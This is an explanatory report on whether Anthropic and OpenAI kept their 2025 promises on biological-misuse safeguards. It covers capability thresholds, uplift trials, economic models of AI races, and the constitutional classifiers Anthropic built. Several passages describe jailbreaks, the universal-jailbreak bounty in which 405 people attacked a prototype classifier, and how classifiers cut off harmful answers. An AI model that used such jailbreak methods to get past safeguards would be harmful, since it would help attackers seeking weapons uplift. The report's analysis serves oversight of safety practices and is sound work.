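# Did AI developers keep their promises on biological-misuse safeguards during the competition of 2025?

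## What had the developers promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many questions about biology at the level of a trained scientist. An answer that helps a student fix a failed laboratory protocol may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. To address this risk, the leading AI developers made voluntary promises from 2023 onwards to test new models for dangerous abilities, and to have stronger catastrophic-misuse safeguards in place once a model came close to giving an attacker real help. These safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model, or a stolen copy of it, to cause mass harm. Developers had to act on these promises in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models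 that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

In February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both foresaw that their models might soon become more dangerous. On 25 February OpenAI published the *Deep research System Card*, the safety report issued with deep research, a product that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" and expected them to reach that point soon. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a day earlier with its ordinary protections, but the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gave a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need the stronger set, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

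Hardly any law compelled either company to act on these warnings. Even a year later Bengio and colleagues found most risk management still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write some practices into law. Meanwhile the rivals were releasing their most capable models within weeks of one another. The main launches of 2025 were:

- January: DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek)
- February: deep research (OpenAI), Grok 3 (xAI), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic)
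- March: Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google)
- April: Llama 4 (Meta), o3 (OpenAI)
- May: Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic)
- July: Grok 4 (xAI), ChatGPT agent (OpenAI)
- August: GPT-5 (OpenAI)
- September: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic)
- November: Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic)

Anthropic activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. A month later, OpenAI warned that its own riskier models were coming, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI then applied its stronger biological safeguards to *ChatGPT agent* and *GPT-5* as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold.

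### How an if-then commitment works

The promises take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a stated capability, its developer must have stated safeguards in place, and where necessary must delay release, or development itself, until it does. His example is a model able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, whose developer must then ensure that customers cannot easily get such help from it. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year can agree on the commitment with people who expect none for decades, because the sceptics expect it to require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation and did not think they would stop companies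 from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

The "if" half needs a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the commitment applies. Karnofsky sketched one that a model crosses if its advice would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers run easier and safer tests instead. Some leave a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when the tests suggest the threshold is near.

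Many of these tests try to estimate uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other resources that person could use. In its trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. Recruits from an outside firm, Sepal, averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27 and 57 percent, an uplift of about 2.1 times in both groups.

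Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Unaided scores were in the mid-twenties, so 5 times would have exceeded a perfect score. Only the 2.8 threshold could be reached on this test, and that required an average score of roughly 67 to 76 percent. One Anthropic employee scored 91 percent, but nobody produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. Writing a plan is also weak evidence of being able to carry it out, which takes materials and hands-on skill. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless proxy tasks.

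The "then" half covers the running product and the model's files. Deployment safeguards apply to the product. The developer trains the model to refuse requests such as help with growing a dangerous pathogen. If the refusal fails, a classifier, which is a separate model that reads prompts and answers, blocks the reply. Staff can also ban the user's account. Attackers try to get around these layers with jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to drop its rules. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper treats reliable refusal as an open problem.

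Weight security means protecting the weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, for example by keeping them on an isolated network that few employees can reach. Without weight security, the deployment safeguards offer little protection, because a thief can train the model to stop refusing and run it on a private machine without classifiers.

### The two biological thresholds in spring 2025

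Both companies reissued their frameworks within two months of the February warnings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, took effect in its new version on 31 March, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) followed on 15 April. They defined their biological thresholds in these terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | CBRN-3 | High capability |
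| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Who receives the help | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| With what | To "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | To "create known biological or chemical threats" |
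| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |

The two thresholds are similar, and a model that crossed one would probably have crossed the other. Both companies chose to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the resources available at a fixed date in the past. Otherwise, every dangerous chatbot already on the market would count as a resource attackers already have, and the next one would seem to add little. OpenAI's baseline of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, is the stricter of the two as written.

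Anthropic's RSP defines the threshold inconsistently. In the main table, a model must be able to help someone create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the appendix of detailed definitions, help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them is enough. A model that could help with production but not deployment would therefore meet the appendix's definition but not the main table's.

The burden of proof matters more. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI left the finding to the "holistic judgment" of an internal Safety Advisory Group. It promised to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross, but it did not promise to treat doubt as a crossing. So OpenAI chose to take the cautious view of ChatGPT agent, whereas Anthropic would have been obliged to. At both companies management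 decided whether to deploy a model, though OpenAI's board could reverse the decision.

Each company promised both safeguards against misuse and security for any model that crossed the threshold. Anthropic had to make its deployment safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, though not against state programs that target Anthropic specifically. OpenAI promised security controls, as well as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it meant an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

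Both had also made promises to governments. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks setting out which severe risks they would consider intolerable (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds they had set.

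### Five tests of a kept promise

Judging the record of 2025 requires asking more than one question, because a company can comply fully with a framework it has just rewritten, or release a well-guarded chatbot alongside an unguarded product built on the same model.

1. Did the developer invoke the threshold in time? A company that never declares the threshold reached never owes the safeguards. Precautionary activation, which means applying the stronger safeguards because the company cannot rule the threshold out, counts as invoking it. There is room for judgment here. On one set of virology tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7 percent. Anthropic would have taken a score below 50 percent as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and one above 80 percent as ruling it in; it weighed the result against its other evidence and kept the ordinary safeguards. The fair standard is whether a company acted once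 its own evidence stopped supporting a "no". Proof of a "yes" might come too late.

2. Were the promised safeguards in place at release? OpenAI promised them "before external deployment". Anthropic left itself some room: if it could not meet ASL-3 at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and failing that it would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. Outsiders can often establish whether a safeguard existed on launch day. Whether it was good enough is harder to settle, since both companies promised outcomes and left the methods largely open. Anthropic's standard was to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model; when the time came, Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to put "significant obstacles" in the likeliest paths to a weapon, which sounds less demanding.

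3. Did the terms stay the same? Both companies reserved the right to revise their frameworks. The Seoul signatories undertook only to give public reasons for a change of approach, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A revision can be an honest correction, yet a threshold that recedes as models approach it protects nobody. The useful comparison is between the terms in force when a company first saw the threshold coming and the terms in force when the model shipped. For OpenAI the starting point is the rule that it restated on 7 February 2025 in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*: it could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. Both spring frameworks also contained a competitor clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead with a dangerous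 model and no comparable protections. Using the clause would break no written term, but the public could lose protection all the same.

4. Did the safeguards cover every product with the capability? One model can reach people through a chatbot, an interface for other businesses' software, an agent that acts on the user's behalf or a partner's cloud service, and an attacker needs only the least guarded of these. OpenAI extended its framework to agents that substantially advance the frontier and to major changes in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights. Anthropic promised to document how its models would meet ASL-3 in partners' environments. An exemption is not automatically a failure: Anthropic allowed versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users, provided that vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent assurance.

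5. Can outsiders check? Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports, to notify the US government when a model needed more than the ordinary protections, and to commission a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. That review would not ask whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI promised to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying and, above the High threshold, information about the safeguards, with redactions where it thought them necessary. It would bring in outside testers where it judged that a launch warranted them. Timing counts as well: deep research already had users when OpenAI promised to publish the system card before expanding access. Some of the secrecy has a good reason, since Anthropic's list of the specific capabilities that worry it, which it treats as sensitive, could guide an attacker.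 The cost is that an outsider can usually establish dates, versions and whether a report exists, but has to rely largely on the company's word that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

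## Why would competition wear away protections for outsiders first?

A company in a hurry to release a model can save time on many kinds of safety work. One prediction is that its choice will depend on who benefits, so competition will wear away third-party protections before customer protections. Customer protections, such as privacy controls and work to reduce wrong answers, mainly benefit the product's own users. Catastrophic-misuse safeguards are a clear case of third-party protections, which mainly benefit people who neither buy nor use the product. A classifier that blocks questions about weaponising a pathogen does nothing noticeable for someone planning a holiday with a chatbot, and it may get in the way of a biologist with a legitimate question.

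This prediction combines three steps that different authors have argued for, mostly when writing about AI safety in general rather than biological weapons. There is no standard version of it.

### The three steps

Customers reward safety that they can notice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), whose three authors worked at OpenAI at the time, sets out the standard economic reasoning. If buyers know how safe a product is and care about it, they will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it, and its maker will lose sales and reputation. Competition can strengthen this incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build on one supplier's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency's mistakes cost it money and help its rivals,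 so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks and counts harm only when it comes back to a firm as a cost. In the model, the supplier may also invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the supplier's position when they sell access to other businesses. Askell and colleagues also doubted that buyers could judge the safety of a complex AI system. This step of the argument is therefore strongest for failures that users notice, and firms could also cut customer protections that nobody notices.

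Economists call harm to strangers an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. They expected AI companies to underinvest in preventing such harms unless liability, regulation or something else made the companies pay for them. Bengio and colleagues add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the incentive to prevent harm is weaker still when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A biological attack might well be hard to trace to a chatbot, and the attacker would take most of the blame.

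Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, comes closest to distinguishing customers from outsiders. Reviewing the economics of accidents, he separates "product" accidents, which hurt customers, from "non-product" accidents, which hurt third parties. Market forces do much to prevent product accidents, while liability matters more for non-product accidents. His categories don't include deliberate misuse, so they apply to biological weapons only by analogy.

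A pandemic would also harm the company's own customers and staff. Askell and colleagues accept that a company would not treat such a widespread harm as wholly external, though it might still give it too little weight. But a customer who worries about pandemics gains almost nothing by paying extra for a well-guarded chatbot if an attacker can use a less guarded one. The developer faces the same problem, and the competitor clauses in both companies' frameworks take this problem into account.

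Competition makes any safeguard that slows or restricts a product a greater commercial disadvantage. A month of testing sets a company back more when a rival may launch in the meantime. Askell and colleagues describe how this can spread. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others fall behind and then have a reason to cut theirs. Restrictions are also more likely to lose customers, because someone who is refused can try another chatbot.

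Askell and colleagues state two assumptions behind this argument. One is that being first brings a real advantage, although late entrants sometimes do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. The other is that safety work contributes less to speed than whatever else the company could spend the money on. If a safeguard also improves the product, competition gives the company no reason to drop it.

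### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a developer has two safeguards, one for customers and one for third parties. The customer protection is worth 8 to the firm in sales and retained customers. The third-party protection prevents an expected harm of 100, but the firm would bear only 4 of that, through lawsuits, lost reputation and so on. A firm that cares only about profit keeps a safeguard if it is worth more to the firm than it costs.

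| Situation | Customer protection (worth 8 to the firm) | Third-party protection (worth 4 to the firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Little rivalry: each costs 2 | Kept | Kept |
| Strong rivalry: each costs 5 | Kept | Dropped |
| Strong rivalry, but the third-party protection is narrow and costs 1.5 | Kept | Kept |

In the second row, the firm gains 1 by dropping the third-party protection, and everyone else loses 96. The danger is the same as in the first row, but guarding against it costs the firm more. If rivalry pushed that cost above 8, the firm would drop the customer protection too, so the prediction is about the order in which firms drop safeguards.

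The third row matters a great deal for biology because a classifier that blocks only a small set of dangerous requests might cost a developer little, even in a fierce race. How much the biological classifiers of 2025 actually cost is an empirical question. Some safeguards also benefit the developer directly. Weight security protects the public, but it also protects the developer's most valuable property, so a developer has reason to pay for a good deal of it even if it ignores the public's safety.

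### What the formal models assume and derive

Several economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of AI races. The earliest of the main ones is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

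When nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level, or full safety if the figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams choose one fifth, which gives an 80 percent chance. If two teams have half that enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

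When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has less room for safety the closer the second team is. The close race of 2025 resembles this case. In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

This model has no customers or bystanders. Every team gets zero if there is a disaster, including the team that caused it, yet the teams still cut safety. So a race can wear away safety even when none of the harm falls on outsiders, and the model gives no reason to expect protections for outsiders to go first.

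The same is true of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They do so because, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of coming second also drives players to race, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

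The models differ on how the number of rivals affects the danger. Polborn (2025) found in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Because the models differ, it would be unwise to read much into the exact number of developers in 2025.

Whether rivals can see each other's actions may matter more. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop, while risking a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but if the news travels slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis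 Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. However, the danger in this model comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the model fits the fear of losing control of an AI system better than the fear of biological misuse by a customer.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes nearest to the externality argument because it separates the harm to society, D, from the part the firm pays as liability, L. In the paper, two firms each decide whether to launch an AI model now or test it for one period first. A safe model gives consumers a benefit of C and earns a firm a profit of 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe model causes the harm D. If a firm launches alone and its model turns out to be safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when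 its rival enters.

To illustrate how the race starts, suppose each model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and L is 5. Launching at once then has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the two firms together would do better to wait for a test that catches every unsafe model. If there is also a 72 percent chance that both models are safe, and both periods count equally, the gain from launching first is 0.72 × (k − 0.5).

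- If the early firm keeps 80 percent of the market, the gain is about 0.22. This exceeds the loss of 0.2, and both firms launch untested.
- If it keeps 70 percent, the gain is about 0.14. A firm now launches early only if it expects its rival to, because two firms that launch together split the market and each loses only 0.1. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.
- If it keeps 60 percent, the gain is about 0.07 and both firms wait.

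This calculation does not include D, so the firms respond only to L, however many strangers would be hurt. Choi and colleagues show that for a single firm without rivals, private and social incentives match when L equals D/(1 + C). In the example above, the firm bears 4 out of 100, so without rivals it would launch too readily if consumers gained less than 24 times as much as it did.

Competition can also lead firms in this model to make the opposite mistake and wait too long to launch. If the two firms' AI systems are likely to share the same flaws and testing is poor, each firm may hold back and let the other find out what goes wrong. Waiting helps a firm in this way only if its rival's launch reveals the danger quickly. An attacker who used a chatbot to prepare a weapon might go undetected for a long time, so developers might learn little about biological risk from a rival's first months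 on the market.

These race models support the claim that rivalry can reduce safety, often under severe assumptions, but none of them divides the victims into users and outsiders. The claim that protections for outsiders wear away first rests on the older economics of externalities, where the evidence is thin. Trout reports that in the simplest models of harm to third parties, competition does not affect how much care firms take once liability is in force. Competition can lower care when safety research has high upfront costs and rivals can copy the results, or when other research is more profitable. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, which also falls largely on outsiders, but later work contradicted that finding.

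### What could keep the safeguards in place

In the worked example, the firm drops the third-party protection because the safeguard costs 5 and the firm bears only 4 of the harm. It would keep the protection if it bore more than 5. The main counter-arguments all rely on such an increase, which need only be small.

Liability is the most direct protection for outsiders. Trout asked whether AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google and Meta clearly could, Anthropic and OpenAI would need investors willing to put in more money, and many start-ups probably could not pay. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance, but he concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem.

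For biological weapons it may be a larger problem than his figure implies. OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion in early 2025 and OpenAI's at $300 billion. A company cannot lose more than it has, so the law could not make either of them bear the full cost of a disaster on that scale. Trout describes research in which firms still take extra care when accidents are the main threat to their survival, but too little when the main threat is a lack of profit. A start-up losing billions to keep up with its rivals looks more like the second case.

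Reputation may give developers a stronger reason to protect outsiders. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole industry. Each developer therefore has a strong reason to prevent one, but because rivals would share the damage from its failure, it still has some incentive to leave expensive precautions to them. A developer that markets itself as careful has more to lose than the others.

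Askell and colleagues also note that a company that releases an unsafe product risks burdensome regulation, so it might keep its promises to show legislators that they need not act. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a firm that would like to be more careful may instead want regulation, because it would bind its rivals as well. In their model, a firm can also slow the race by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors then slow down too. The if-then commitments could have worked this way, but they were weak because each company could rewrite its own.

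Staff can also protect outsiders if they choose to use their leverage for that. Askell and colleagues point out that people run companies, and that employees at technology firms had already shown how much they cared about the effects of their work. They treat the purely profit-seeking company as an implausible worst case. AI researchers have leverage because they are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. Trout cites November 2023, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The threat was credible, but the staff were using it to get Altman back, not to demand stronger safeguards.

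### What each view predicts for 2025

These arguments lead to different expectations about what developers would do once their models came near the biological thresholds. Armstrong and colleagues and Askell and colleagues wrote before the events, while the modelling papers of 2026 came afterwards. None of them forecast what would happen to any particular safeguard, so the expectations below are inferences from their reasoning.

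| View | What one would expect to see in 2025 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' protections go first | Developers delay, narrow or drop costly third-party protections while they keep or improve customer protections. Cheap, narrow third-party protections survive. | Costly third-party protections hold, or customer protections give way just as often. |
| A race wears away all safety work | Both kinds shrink, most of all when rivals are close together. | Developers add substantial safeguards in the middle of a close race. |
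| Liability, reputation, regulation and staff hold the line | Third-party protections hold even when they are costly, above all at companies with a reputation for caution or a great deal to lose. | The companies with most at stake cut costly third-party protections as readily as the others. |
| Visibility decides | Safeguards that rivals can observe hold, and other companies copy them. Work that nobody outside can see slips. | Rivals ignore a visible safeguard, or hidden work holds up equally well. |

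A biological classifier that stayed in place all year would be weak evidence by itself, because its survival fits the first view if it put little burden on the developer and the third view if the burden was heavy. Third-party protections are more informative when they clearly required a sacrifice from the developer, such as postponing a launch, spending several weeks on outside testing, or holding back a profitable feature.

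The first view also becomes impossible to refute if safeguards count as cheap whenever developers keep them and expensive whenever developers drop them. Their cost therefore has to be estimated from separate evidence, such as delays, computing bills and wrongly refused customers.

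## What did Anthropic do when it could no longer rule out dangerous biological ability?

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that clearly needed them. In tests in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps towards a weapon and made fewer critical mistakes than earlier models, but some outside experts thought it still made too many for a complete attempt to succeed. Anthropic kept the model at the ordinary level, ASL-2, and sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring.

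After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 safeguards even if tests had not shown it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections working before they might be required and expected the first version to need debugging. It first tried the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a programme with the security firm HackerOne that paid outsiders who found ways past them.

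On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer show that Opus 4 fell below the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had not found that the model crossed it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave TIME the example of someone trying to synthesise something like COVID.

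### What the tests found

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but a high score doesn't prove that it is strong enough. To prove that, the company needs rule-in tests, which set a higher bar and usually involve trials with people.

The most direct evidence came from repeating the weapons-acquisition trial that Anthropic had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with groups of 8 to 10 outside recruits. The control group, which worked without a model, scored an average of 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for the group using Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for the group using Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors.

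These were the main published results for the two models, from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4:

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial (uplift) | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
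| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% (27 questions) | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Near human level on three | Human level on three |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's 2.8 threshold, but the company decided it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible because the groups were small. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of almost 2.9. Sonnet 4 would have reached 2.8 only if the control group had averaged 15 percent or less.

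The uplift figure also depends on the scoring rubric. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The 2.8 threshold stayed the same, so if the new rubric generally produces lower ratios, the threshold became harder to reach.

In the virology tasks, Opus 4 worked as an agent with specialised tools. It had to design the steps for acquiring a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. It scored above the rule-in threshold on one task and just below it on the other, mainly because it had become better at designing genetic sequences.

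Other tests were less informative. On the 33 weapons questions, both new models did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18, but Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. On a test of practical virology from the non-profit SecureBio, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1 percent, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous ability. In another SecureBio test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every model met only one of these two requirements.

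Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of obtaining a weapon. They thought Sonnet 4 had improved too, but not by enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

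None of this shows that an amateur could build a weapon with Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to build one, partly because written exercises leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests suggested that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

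Ho and Berg also counted ten biological tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A developer that runs fewer tests has fewer chances to find a reason to act. They considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody had published results for o4-mini from a trial like Anthropic's.

### Could Anthropic really rule out Sonnet 4?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, still put the burden of proof on the company. It also required the company's assessment to allow for improvements that users could make after release with widely available methods.

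The weapons-acquisition trial and Deloitte's questioning both supported leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. But the trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Sonnet 4 scored between 50 and 80 percent on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation.

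Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a more basic objection in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Anthropic published many scores and thresholds but did not explain which of them had determined its conclusion. It repeatedly said that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. He also called the thresholds for the uplift trial and the weapons questions absurd. As in February, the trial's 5-times threshold was higher than a perfect score. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a raw gain of 0.8, which people starting from 25 percent could not reach either unless scores could exceed 100. Ho and Berg noted that Anthropic had not published the scale's upper limit.

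The best defence of the decision is that Sonnet 4 was not much more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been on sale at ASL-2 for three months. Its uplift was 1.70, compared with 1.53 for the older model, and Deloitte rated the two as similar. Releasing it probably added little danger. But this argument holds only if the February decision was right, and by then Anthropic had already seen the model's abilities rising.

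Anthropic did well with Opus 4 on the first of the five tests, whether a developer invoked the threshold in time, because it acted without waiting for proof. Its decision on Sonnet 4 may well have been correct, but the published evidence falls short of the demonstration its policy required. Some results are secret, so the full case may be stronger.

### Did the activation fulfil a promise or go beyond it?

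By launch day, Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards for Opus 4. The policy obliged the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not rule that out, and the system card reports that the tests could not rule out ASL-3. In a later post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave the same reason for the decision. Anthropic's announcement correctly noted that the policy allowed the company to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, but by presenting the activation as proactive, it made the step sound more voluntary than it was.

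Anthropic went beyond its promise earlier in the spring, when it chose to prepare the safeguards without waiting for the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credited the company for this attitude in *Claude 4 You*. He argued that a company facing possible danger can either look for a technical reason why its precautions don't apply or follow the spirit of its policy, and that what matters is whether it can rule the danger out.

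The early preparation also had commercial value. Anthropic had found that a model takes longer to assess as it gets closer to a threshold, and it was still assessing Opus 4 at launch. Having ASL-3 ready let it sell the model while the assessment continued. Otherwise, it would have had to delay the launch or find interim measures that gave the same assurance. The activation protected the public, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would have delayed a launch to do so.

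Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. This is compatible with the promise if the company meets the same burden of proof as before. A lack of proof that the model is dangerous would not be enough.

### How the classifiers work

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that check conversations as they happen. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had published the method in January in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards on almost every question in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of limited use.

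Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of allowed and forbidden content. In the paper's example on chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and helping to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. For Opus 4, Anthropic added a category between these, for uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to weapons.
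2. A language model without safeguards writes thousands of questions and answers that fit each category.
3. Software rewrites these examples in other languages, rephrases them and disguises them with known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic trains classifiers on the results, together with a large stock of harmless conversations so that they learn not to block ordinary questions.

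One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system cuts off the answer. Training penalises the classifier for wrong estimates at every token, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The input classifier helps catch requests for a coded answer that would look innocent to anyone who had not seen the question.

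To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail to that model. The prototype also refused far too many harmless questions to be practical.

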